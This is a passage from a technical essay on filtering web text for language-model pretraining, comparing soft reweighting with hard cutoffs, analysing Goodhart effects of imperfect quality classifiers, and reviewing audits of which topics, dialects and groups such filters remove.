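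The opposite problem arises when most documents have nearly the same score. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses a standard identity for exponential tilts: as 1/β increases, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score. The average score therefore changes at a rate equal to the score's variance. If the normal scores in the example had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the same β of 0.57 would raise the average score by only 0.0175, so a value of β means little without the spread of the scores. A percentile cutoff keeps the same fraction of documents whatever the spread, though with scores this close it may be selecting mostly on classifier noise.

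Toxicity scores often cluster in this way. In a hypothetical corpus, 98% of documents score 0.98 and the other 2%, which are abusive, score 0.1. A tilt with β = 1 reduces the abusive share from 2% to 0.84%. A cutoff anywhere between the two scores reduces it to zero, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the original corpus and an effective sample size of 98%. When the unwanted text is rare and clearly separate, a soft scheme can improve on those last two figures only slightly.

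A tilt also changes a topic's share of the corpus according to all of the topic's scores, whereas a cutoff changes it according to only the fraction of its pages that score above t. A small topic whose pages are consistently competent but rarely outstanding might have the same average score as the corpus, 0, but half the spread. In the normal example, this topic's share of the corpus falls by 68% under the tilt and by 95% under the cutoff of 1.28, which only 0.5% of its pages exceed.

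### Three ways to apply soft weights

**Weighting the loss.** The developer trains on every document and multiplies each document's loss by its weight. This follows the tilt exactly but uses as much computing on a document with a tiny weight as on one with a large weight. In the normal example, the half of the corpus with scores below zero takes half the computing and contributes 4% of the total weight. The updates are also noisy because a batch of 1,000 documents has an effective sample size of roughly 46. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026), a study of robot learning, compares loss weighting with a top-50% filter and quality labels based on the same scores.

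In **repeated sampling**, the developer draws documents at random with probability proportional to their weight and puts each one back after drawing it. The average update is the same as with loss weighting, but more of the computation is spent on documents with higher weights. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes document selection, or choosing which documents to keep, from domain reweighting, or choosing how much of each domain to sample. Repeated sampling by score sets how much to sample each individual document.

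The drawback of exponential weighting is that it repeats high-scoring documents. If a run draws a tenth as many documents as the pool holds, a document with a score of 0 appears 0.02 times on average, one with a score of 3 appears four times, and one with a score of 4 appears 24 times. In the experiments cited earlier, training on the same text up to four times did almost no harm, but 24 times is far beyond that. A developer can cap the number of repeats, but this lowers the average score of the documents drawn.

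**Sampling without replacement.** In this method, a document can be chosen only once. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, chose training documents in this way, with a parameter τ that plays the role of β. Drawing one document at a time and recalculating the probabilities after each draw would be slow for a large corpus. They used a shortcut called the Gumbel top-k trick:

1. Divide each document's score by τ.
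2. Draw a random number U between 0 and 1 for each document and add −log(−log U), which is called Gumbel noise.
3. Keep the k documents with the largest totals.

The trick works because ranking documents by s/τ plus Gumbel noise, from largest to smallest, is the same as ranking them by (−log U)/exp(s/τ), from smallest to largest. Since −log U has an exponential distribution, this second quantity is the waiting time for a random event that occurs at rate exp(s/τ). The probability that a given document has the shortest waiting time is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is exactly its probability under the tilt. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so once the shortest has elapsed, the same rule applies to the remaining documents. The k documents with the shortest waiting times are therefore a sample drawn one at a time without replacement.

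As τ approaches zero, the noise stops affecting which documents are selected, and the method becomes a plain top-k cutoff. Every document has the same chance of being selected as τ grows without limit, because the scores no longer have any effect.

At intermediate values of τ, the selected sample has a lower average score than the exponential weights alone would give, because a document can't appear more than once however large its weight. Selecting a tenth of a large pool with standard normal scores at 1/τ = 1.755 gives an average score of about 1.29, while the weights alone would give 1.755. The gap closes when the sample is a small part of the pool or τ is large.

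Wettig and colleagues rescaled their ratings to a variance of 1, so that values of τ are comparable across criteria, and selected 30 billion tokens from 260 billion. If the ratings were normally distributed, sampling at τ = 2 would raise the average rating by just under 0.5, with a KL divergence from the original corpus of about 0.1 nats. Taking the highest-rated documents would raise the average by 1.69, with a divergence of 2.16 nats. The models trained at τ = 2 predicted held-out text better than those trained on the highest-rated documents, but the two selections differ so much in strength that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a soft boundary.

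### GPT-3's random threshold

OpenAI used a soft rule to filter Common Crawl for GPT-3, as described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). A classifier scored each document by how much it resembled a reference set of curated text. OpenAI then drew a random number for each document with NumPy's Pareto function, using a shape of 9, and kept the document if the number exceeded 1 minus the score. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, describes this as relaxing a hard threshold by drawing it at random for each document.

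The probability of keeping a document depends on which Pareto distribution the function uses. The classical version starts at 1. Since 1 minus a score between 0 and 1 is never more than 1, every document would pass. But NumPy's documentation specifies a shifted version that starts at 0, with density a/(1 + x)^(a+1) for shape a. The probability of a draw above x is then (1 + x)^(−a). Substituting a = 9 and x = 1 − s gives

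P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−9).

| Classifier score | Probability of keeping the document |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% (1 in 512) |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 1 | 100% |

Even a document with the lowest possible score has a small chance of being kept under this rule, which fits the stated aim of keeping mostly high-scoring documents while still including some unlike the reference set. The rule is close to an exponential tilt but gets steeper as the score rises, with the local equivalent of β falling from 0.22 at a score of 0 to 0.11 at a score of 1. An exponential tilt with the same 512-to-1 ratio between the two ends would keep 4.4% of documents with a score of 0.5. Keeping documents at random like this requires the weights to have a maximum, which is scaled to a probability of 1. Scores between 0 and 1 guarantee a maximum weight, but normally distributed scores don't because they have no upper limit.

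A larger shape makes the rule stricter. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open corpus, reports that the rule, applied with the corpus's own classifier, keeps 58.9% of Common Crawl documents at shape 1, 23.9% at shape 3 and 6.0% at shape 9. The corpus's developers chose 3 because it gave them the amount of text they needed.

Those shares are enough to estimate how far the rule moves the distribution. If f(a) is the share kept at shape a, the KL divergence is −log f(a) plus a times the slope of log f(a). With the slope estimated from the published values, the divergence is about 0.26 nats at shape 3 and 1.8 nats at shape 9. Hard cutoffs that kept the same shares would give 1.43 and 2.81 nats. At shape 3, the rule discards three quarters of the documents but leaves the mix of text fairly close to the original, because much of what it discards is a random sample of the pool.

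### When exclusion matters more than the average

The average score is a sensible target when each weak document does a little harm and a little good. A clumsy product description wastes some training, but a thousand of them may contain facts and phrasings that the best pages lack. The forum post about a brother's overdose scored above 62% of the pool, so a top-10% cutoff removes it. If scores are normally distributed, the tilt in the worked example gives it 37% of the average weight, so it and similar posts would remain a small part of the training text.

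For hazardous text, the average is the wrong target, because a single document can contain a complete dangerous procedure. Suppose that 10,000 documents in a pool of a billion contain such instructions and that a classifier recognises 99% of them. A cutoff removes those and leaves the 100 that the classifier missed. A tilt that gives each recognised document a hundredth of the average weight leaves the same 100, plus about 99 appearances of recognised documents in a run of a billion draws, so it roughly doubles the model's exposure to the instructions. If the classifier recognised only half of the documents, 5,000 would remain under either method, and the choice would hardly matter.

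Exclusion also adds little divergence when the target is rare. Removing even a million documents from the billion, to be safe, adds only 0.001 nats, though the harmless documents among them may come mostly from one field, such as virology. The same reasoning favours a cutoff for text that a developer has no legal right to use, because training on it at a reduced weight still uses it.

A developer can combine the two methods by applying a cutoff to a hazard score and exponential weights to a quality score s(x). Among all distributions that exclude the hazardous documents and reach a chosen average quality, the closest to the base is p(x) · exp(s(x)/β) on the remaining documents, rescaled to sum to 1. The proof is the same as for the tilt, with p_A in place of p. Using a single score for both purposes works less well, because well-written instructions for making a poison may get a high quality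 score, and a quality tilt would then make them more common.

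## What a strict cutoff selects when the score is imperfect

A high average score is useful only if the score tracks how much a document improves the model. The score is a proxy for this, so we can write it as S = V + E, where V is the document's true value for training and E is the classifier's error. Some documents pass a cutoff because of a high E rather than a high V.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds, two of which can arise from threshold selection alone. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so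 selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches unusual cases where the proxy relates to the goal differently than it does in ordinary ones.

### Normal errors give diminishing returns

Suppose a document's score is its true value V plus an error E, where V and E are independent and standard normal. The score then has a variance of 2, so the top 10% of documents have an average score of 1.755 × √2, or about 2.48. V and E contribute equally to the score, so half of that average is true value and half is error.

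| Retention rate | Average score | Average true value | Average true value with a perfect score | Correlation of score and value among kept documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 | 0.25 |

Each row after the second discards nine tenths of the remaining documents for a smaller gain than the row before, but the true value never falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the general formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When the true value V and the score's error E both average zero, a document with score s has an expected true value of s · Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(E)), which always rises with s. When they trained language models against an imperfect score, the true objective rose and then declined, so they concluded that something other than this kind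 of noise was involved. The same reasoning counts against the explanation in an earlier paper by Gao, which attributed a decline under strict filtering to regressional Goodhart, the effect of such noise.

If a document's score is its true value v plus an error E that is independent of v, the document passes the threshold t with probability P(E ≥ t − v), which can't fall as v rises. Better documents are therefore at least as likely to pass as worse ones, so whatever the distribution of E, the average true value of the kept set can't be lower than that of the whole pool.

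### Heavy-tailed errors can cancel the gain

By Bayes' rule, the distribution of true value in the kept set is p(v) · P(E ≥ t − v)/α. The cutoff therefore weights documents of true value v by the probability that their error is large enough to lift them over the threshold. If the error is standard normal, a document with a true value of 2 is about 120 times as likely to pass a threshold of 3 as a document with a true value of 0, and about 32,000 times as likely to pass a threshold of 6. If the chance of an error above x falls in proportion to 1/x³, the better document is about twice as likely to pass a threshold of 10, but only 6% more likely to pass a threshold of 100.

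*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about this, both of which assume that V and E are independent and that V has a finite mean.

- **Heavy-tailed error.** Suppose E is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as one error does. Suppose also that t^p · P(V > t)/P(E > t) tends to zero for some p above 1, so that high values are much rarer than high errors. Then, as the threshold rises, the average true value of the kept set returns to the average of the whole pool.
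- **Light-tailed error.** Suppose P(E > t + 1)/P(E > t) tends to zero and V has no upper limit. Then the average true value of the kept set grows without limit.

Power laws and lognormal distributions are subexponential, while normal errors meet the light-tailed condition. Exponential errors meet neither condition. If their tail decays at rate λ, the cutoff weights items of true value v in proportion to exp(λv), and raising the threshold doesn't strengthen this weighting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this produces a plateau when the goal is bounded.

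The proof for heavy tails divides documents by their true value. Documents with values near the middle of the distribution are all about equally likely to pass a high threshold, because the error's tail is so flat there, so their relative frequencies hardly change. The proof then shows that all other documents make up a negligible share of those that pass. Very low values are rare and need an even larger error. Documents that combine a fairly high value with a fairly high error are rarer than documents with one enormous error, and documents with values high enough to pass with almost no help from error are rarer still. For light tails, the proof takes any level c and compares documents below c with those above c + 1. Documents in the lower group need at least one more unit of error, which becomes almost impossible to get at high thresholds.

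Both theorems describe a limit, but a developer needs to know what happens when the cutoff keeps 10% or 1% of the data. We can calculate this exactly for El-Mhamdi and Hoang's combination of a bounded goal and power-law error. Suppose true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.1/x)³. The score's correlation with true value is then 0.96, which looks excellent.

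| Retention rate | Average true value | Average true value with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 8% | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.995 |
| 0.1% | 0.72 | 0.9995 |

The average value of the retained documents peaks at a retention rate of about 8%. For any threshold t above 1.1, it equals t/(2t − 1), which falls towards one half as t rises. Past the peak, the score also starts to rank the retained documents in the wrong order. A document of value v that passes exceeds the threshold by (t − v)/2 on average, because with power-law errors, documents that need a larger error to pass tend to overshoot by more. At 1% retention, the worthless documents that pass exceed the threshold by 0.61 on average, and the perfect ones by 0.11.

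For such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, keeping at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the pool, where ρ is the score's correlation with true value. That minimum is about half the pool at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. The rule is conservative in this example, where it sets the minimum at 30%.

Kwa and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in simulations that drew up to 65,536 random items and took the one with the highest score. In most of the simulations, the standard deviation of true value was twice that of the error. The selected item's true value kept rising with more draws when the error was normal, but usually started to decline between 100 and 1,000 draws when the error was lognormal or otherwise heavy-tailed. That range corresponds roughly to keeping 1% to 0.1% of a pool.

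The outcome depends on whether the true values or the scoring errors have the heavier tail. *Bayesian surprise* (2017), a blog post on statistics, considers a single large observation when the true value is normal and the error follows the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. The most likely true value is then 1 for a score of 2, but 0.74 for a score of 3 and 0.20 for a score of 10. If instead the true value is Cauchy and the error is normal, the most likely true value stays close to the score. A strict cutoff would therefore work very well if a few documents were enormously valuable and the classifier made only modest errors.

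### Errors that depend on the document

A stricter cutoff can lower the average true value of the documents kept even without heavy-tailed error, if the error depends on a document's value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is standard normal. The classifier scores documents with values between −1 and 1 with a normal error of standard deviation 2, and scores all others exactly. The error averages zero at every level of value, but very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre documents, since only their scores can be raised by a large error. The average true value is 0.74 when the cutoff keeps 37% of documents, 0.57 at 14% and 0.34 at 5%. In the limit of a very high cutoff, the average approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because the mediocre documents with values near 1 need the smallest errors to pass. That is still far below the average that independent normal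 error would allow.

If the score's error depends on an item's true value, filtering can also make the kept set worse than the pool. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has the same mean and variance at every level of true value, but its upper tail is thickest for the worst items. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the kept items falls without limit. A web corpus would resemble this case if the pages with the most extreme errors were mostly spam that imitates useful text.

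A correlation between true value (V) and error (E) isn't enough to make the average value of the kept data rise and then fall as the cutoff tightens. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses the case where the two are jointly normal with covariance c. The expected true value at a high score is then proportional to (Var(V) + c)/(Var(V) + Var(E) + 2c) times the score, which is a straight line. If the line slopes downwards, even a loose cutoff makes the corpus worse, and a developer who checked a random sample would see that higher scores went with lower value. A decline that begins only at strict cutoffs requires the relationship between score and value to change at high scores, as in extremal Goodhart.

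Gao and colleagues describe a plausible way this could happen. If longer answers are always better in the data used to train a scoring model, the model may learn to reward length even when extra length no longer helps. A quality classifier whose reference set is full of instructions could similarly learn to reward numbered steps and a helpful tone. These features might accompany useful content on ordinary pages, but the highest-scoring pages might be templated ones that contain little else.

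Some evidence points to dependence rather than heavy tails, though it comes from a different kind of scorer. Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, which rate a language model's answers by how much people would like them. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, so Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues observed to dependence between error and true value. They didn't measure the errors themselves, and neither paper tested classifiers that rate web pages for pretraining.

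### Good documents can make a narrow corpus

In all these models, the value of a corpus is the average value of its documents. In training, however, the thousandth good explanation of photosynthesis adds less than the first. A cutoff can therefore make the trained model worse even if tightening it always raises the average value of the documents.

Suppose half the pool is explanatory prose and half is dialogue, and true value follows a standard normal distribution in each half. The classifier scores dialogue at its true value but scores explanatory prose 1 point too high, because that prose resembles the reference set. Dialogue then falls from 50% of the pool to 13% of the top tenth and 5% of the top hundredth, while the average true value rises from 0 to 1.59 and then to 2.49. A model trained on the top hundredth would see high-value documents but very little conversation. Gao found that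 book-like and medical text became rarer under strict filtering, which is consistent with this kind of bias but could also occur with the kind of errors described above.

Ranking within each half, as the Olmo 3 developers did within topics, would remove the problem here, but it wouldn't help with a kind of text the developer hadn't thought to separate.

### What heavy tails mean for a bounded score

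Quality classifiers often return a probability between 0 and 1. A strictly heavy-tailed distribution has no upper limit, so errors on this scale can't be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that the same is true of errors from any model with a limited input length. They call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

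The scale of the scores doesn't affect which documents a cutoff selects. Converting probabilities to log-odds stretches the gap between 0.99 and 0.9999 from about 0.01 to 4.6, and converting them to percentile ranks may shrink it to almost nothing. Both conversions preserve the order of the documents, so the top 1% stays the same. Rescaling can make the weights in exponential reweighting less extreme, but it can't fix a bad ranking for a hard cutoff. A histogram of scores also can't show whether a strict cutoff will backfire, since the same ranking can look light-tailed on one scale and heavy-tailed on another.

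The important quantity is how much more often good documents pass the chosen cutoff than mediocre ones. In another invented example, documents' true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the classifier ranks 99% of the documents in the correct order. It places the other 1% at the top regardless of their value. The average true value is 1.62 for the top 10%, peaks at about 1.72 for the top 5%, and drops to 1.33 for the top 2%. The top 1% consists entirely of misranked documents, so its average is 0, the same as the pool's. Even if every score lies between 0 and 1, a small share of gross errors has the same effect as a heavy tail once the retention rate approaches that share.

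### Predictions that separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results if people, or a strong model that doesn't share the classifier's errors, rate samples of the kept documents at several cutoffs:

| Explanation | Average rating as the cutoff tightens | Mix of documents at the strictest cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal error | Keeps rising, but more slowly | Moves towards the most valuable kinds |
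| Independent heavy-tailed error | Rises, then falls back towards the pool average | Returns towards the original mix |
| Error that depends on the document | Can rise and then fall, even below the pool average | Moves towards pages that share the misleading features |
| Narrow corpus | Can keep rising while the model gets worse | Loses whole kinds of text |

The third column assumes that independent error is unrelated to topic and style as well as to value. If that assumption holds, also requiring a high score from a second classifier with unrelated errors should help a lot, because a bad page would get through only if both classifiers overrated it. Majka and El-Mhamdi propose combining several proxies for a similar reason. A second classifier with the same reference set would do little about shared errors, but one with a different reference set might help. To test whether a corpus is too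 narrow, one can add back some lower-scoring text of the missing kinds. If the model improves although the average rating falls, narrowness was at least part of the problem.

Training experiments also have to keep the number of distinct tokens fixed, so that repetition can't explain a decline at the strictest cutoffs.

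## What audits find missing from filtered corpora

An audit compares a corpus before and after filtering, without training a model on either version. Researchers sort the documents by topic, dialect, author or place and calculate what share of each group passes the filter. Sorting is usually the hardest part, since web pages rarely state who wrote them or in what dialect, and sorting mistakes make the pass rates less accurate.

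### Subjects and formats that pass

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) give detailed figures on subject matter in *Organize the Web*. They began with 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated. A large language model sorted a sample of pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as "tutorial" and "comment section", and a small classifier trained on those labels sorted the rest. Where the large model was at least 75% confident about a topic, the small one agreed with it 93.5% of the time. The researchers then ranked all the pages with two public quality classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's, and kept the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens under each, a retention rate α of 15%.

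They report each topic's share before and after filtering. The topic-share formula, rearranged, turns those shares into pass rates:

P(A | T) = α × (new share of T) / (old share of T).

FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept 15% of the tokens in the pool. Science and technology grew from 4.1% of the pool to 15.8% of the selected text, so the classifier kept 58% of its tokens (0.15 × 15.8/4.1), or 4.7 billion of 8.2 billion. Entertainment fell from 8.1% to 1.6%, so the classifier kept 3% of its tokens, or about 0.5 billion of 16.2 billion. A token from a science page was about 20 times as likely to be kept as one from an entertainment page.

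| Topic or format | Share of pool | Share after FineWeb-Edu | Pass rate | Share after DCLM | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 58% | 8.4% | 31% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 33% | 7.6% | 18% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 3% | 8.8% | 16% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3% | 3.8% | 8% |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% | 3% | 4.7% | 24% |
| *Knowledge articles* | 3.6% | 15.2% | 63% | 6.9% | 29% |
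| *Comment sections* | 8.3% | 4.4% | 8% | 12.4% | 22% |
| *Creative writing* | 1.9% | 1.3% | 10% | 5.4% | 43% |
| *Product pages* | 11.5% | 4.1% | 5% | 2.8% | 4% |
| *User reviews* | 1.9% | 0.2% | 2% | 1.2% | 9% |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier predicts educational value, so a high pass rate for science is partly what its developers wanted. The reference set for DCLM's classifier consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4, which may be why it keeps a much larger share of comment sections and creative writing than FineWeb-Edu's does. The share of pages about games falls to almost nothing under one classifier and rises under the other.

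Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of each filter's benefit comes from these shifts alone. For each filter, they trained a model with about a billion parameters on random pages, sampled to match the mix of topics and formats that the filter had produced. Matching the mix gave 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on nine benchmarks and 35% of DCLM's. At this scale, FineWeb-Edu's classifier helps largely by changing the mix of topics and formats, while DCLM's helps more by selecting particular pages within each topic and format.

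### How a reference set's subjects get into the score

A short calculation shows why a score that is meant to measure quality also depends on the subject. Suppose a classifier learns to tell a reference set from ordinary web text, with equal amounts of each. Let r(x) be the probability of page x in the reference set and c(x) its probability on the web. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the log-odds that the classifier gives the page are log(r(x)/c(x)). A page's probability is the share of its topic T times its probability within that topic, so the log-odds split in two:

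log(r(x)/c(x)) = log(r(T)/c(T)) + log(r(x | T)/c(x | T)).

The first term is the same for every page on a topic and depends only on how much more common the topic is in the reference set than on the web. In an invented example, news makes up 30% of the reference set and 5% of the web, so every news page starts with a bonus of log 6, or 1.8. Home repair makes up 0.5% of the reference set and 5% of the web, so every home-repair page starts with a penalty of 2.3. To score as high as an average news page, a home-repair page would have to resemble the reference set's few home-repair pages about 60 times as strongly as the news page resembles the set's news pages. The score can be split in the same way by length, dialect, format or use of the first person.

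In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this directly. They collected 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl that had an "about" page, grouped them into 50 topics by the words on those pages, and randomly chose one other page from each site. They then ran six filters for quality and four for English on the chosen pages. Four of the quality filters were classifiers that had learned from the same ordinary web text and differed only in their reference sets.

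One audit tested each classifier with two cutoffs, a strict one that keeps only the top 10% of pages and a loose one that drops only the bottom 10%. If topic made no difference, 10% of the pages on every topic would pass the strict cutoff. With pages linked from Reddit as the reference set, 32% of pages from news and media sites passed. With Wikipedia as the reference set, pages about research and universities passed most often, at 26%. The loose cutoff should likewise drop 10% of every topic, but the Wikipedia classifier dropped 22% of pages from cleaning and similar service businesses, and the Reddit classifier dropped 20% of pages about real estate.

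Vocabulary seems to explain much of this effect. Lucy and colleagues identified words typical of particular occupations and compared pages that used many of them with pages that used few. Pages that used many scored higher in occupations that already scored well, but no higher, and sometimes lower, in occupations that scored badly. The scoring method matters as well as the reference set. A filter that measured how predictable a page was to a simple model of Wikipedia ranked the topics quite differently from the classifier that used Wikipedia as its reference set (rank correlation 0.38).

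A quality filter's bias toward certain topics is easiest to see when comparing texts of the same kind. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier from its published description, with Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as the reference set. They used it to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with examiners' grades and depended far more on the essay question. After controlling for grade, essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored 67 percentage points higher than essays on the comparison question.

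The same classifier gave similar scores to about 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, with no statistically significant difference between the two groups. It also scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama below fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues point out that none of these human standards is neutral, but a score that matches none of them is hard to defend as a general measure of quality.

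### Schools, occupations and individual writers

People in different places and jobs write about different things, so a difference in scores between topics becomes a difference in scores between authors. Gururangan and colleagues studied this with 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. They matched each school to census and education data through its ZIP code and county. They compared scores, which run from 0 to 1, without applying a cutoff.

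Subject had a large effect here too. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, compared with a piece about food, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average, and one about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

The school's location had a smaller effect. Across 968 schools, each of these went with a rise of about one point in the average score:

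- a county whose population was 14 percentage points more urban
- a ZIP code with 17 percentage points more college-educated adults
- home values twice as high
- a school four times as large

Together, the school and neighbourhood variables explained only 14% of the variation in schools' average scores.

The effect of a score difference on the corpus depends on how a developer uses the score. GPT-3's random threshold kept a page of score s with probability (2 − s)^(−9). If the rebuilt classifier's scores behave like the original's, an article that scores 0.75 would have a 13% chance of being kept, compared with 1.5% for one that scores 0.40. The estimated difference between a fully rural and a fully urban county is 6.9 points. Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.569 would increase an article's chance from 2.6% to 4.0%, so the urban students' articles could be about 50% more likely to enter the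 corpus.

Lucy and colleagues studied adults' web pages, using a model to find phrases such as "I am a designer" on about pages. With the Reddit-linked reference set, 43% of game developers' pages and 34% of software engineers' pages scored in the top tenth, while 31% of home inspectors' pages and about 25% of estate agents' pages scored in the bottom tenth. With Wikipedia as the reference set, sopranos' and conductors' pages scored high, but the loose cutoff removed about 20% of pages by people who described themselves as "momma" or "mama", twice the average rate. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower under all five model-based quality filters, though the relationship was weak.

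Individuals' pages passed more often than organisations' under every filter, partly because so many organisations' pages are short, repetitive product listings. The researchers had expected the opposite, since organisations can afford editors. A widely used set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Personal blogs also gained under DCLM's classifier, rising from 22.9% of Wettig and colleagues' pool to 26.0%, but they fell to 16.2% under FineWeb-Edu's.

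### What harm filters remove besides harmful text

The best-documented harm filter is the public word list used to build C4, which removes any page that contains a listed word. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 from its April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot with and without the list. The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million (8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The removed pages average about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

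Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Among the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal. When they read a sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the documents mentioning these words were offensive or sexual, so the list did roughly what its users intended, but it also discarded discussion of same-sex marriage and relationships.

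A model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations estimated whether each document resembled the English of mostly Black, Hispanic or white neighbourhoods. By its estimates, the word list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

Documents in African American English make up 0.07% of C4 after filtering. The topic-share formula gives their share before the word list was applied as 0.07% × 0.924/0.58, or about 0.11%, where 0.924 is the overall pass rate and 0.58 is the pass rate for the dialect. The list worsens the shortage, but without it the dialect would still account for only about one document in 900. The rest of the shortage could come from the crawl, from C4's earlier filters (one of which requires 99% confidence that a page is in English), or from a dialect model that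 was trained on tweets and misclassifies longer texts.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on the same text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot and searched them for names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They took each person's gender and origin from Wikidata, classing origin as Western or post-colonial. They then measured how many mentions of these people each filter removed, using a threshold of 0.8 for the two classifiers that return probabilities, Perspective and profanity-check.

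| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma, an open corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia reference set | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
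| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked reference set | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters make women's underrepresentation worse. The direction is clear, but the counts in their samples imply a small effect, with women accounting for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after C4's word list. The quality classifier with the Reddit-linked reference set raises women's share to 24.7%, a larger effect in the opposite direction. Some groups lose more than these averages suggest. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which isn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. The method counts only people well known enough to have a database entry.

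Their samples also show that a quality classifier is a poor substitute for a harm filter. The classifier with the Reddit-linked reference set kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that at least one harm filter had flagged, so flagged sentences were about a quarter more common in the retained text than in the original.

The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues, in which four filters gave very different results for Central Americans, also compared other groups. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. The hate-speech list flagged a smaller share of sentences about transgender people than about cisgender people (3.5% against 5.7%) because it contains few slurs aimed at transgender people.

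These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they show which filter was responsible, not how likely a sentence about a group is to be removed. If the filters flagged one in a thousand sentences about some country, all for sexual vocabulary, C4's list would have a flag rate of 100% for that country even though the corpus lost almost nothing. The figures from Dodge and colleagues and from Stranisci and Hardmeier are the ones to use for removal rates.

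### Cases where keeping and removing both do harm

The two people who judged 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues, both linguistics students, also described the harm that keeping or removing a sentence might do. The researchers grouped the answers:

| Subject | Harm if the sentence stays | Sentences | Harm if it goes | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as commodities | 41 | Makes sex workers less visible | 22 |
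| Race | Objectifies people by race | 32 | Leaves a group less represented | 37 |
| Politics | Spreads a slanted account | 17 | Loses a political viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | Invites risky behaviour | 35 | Loses practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Spreads hate or discrimination | 14 | Loses first-person testimony | 16 |

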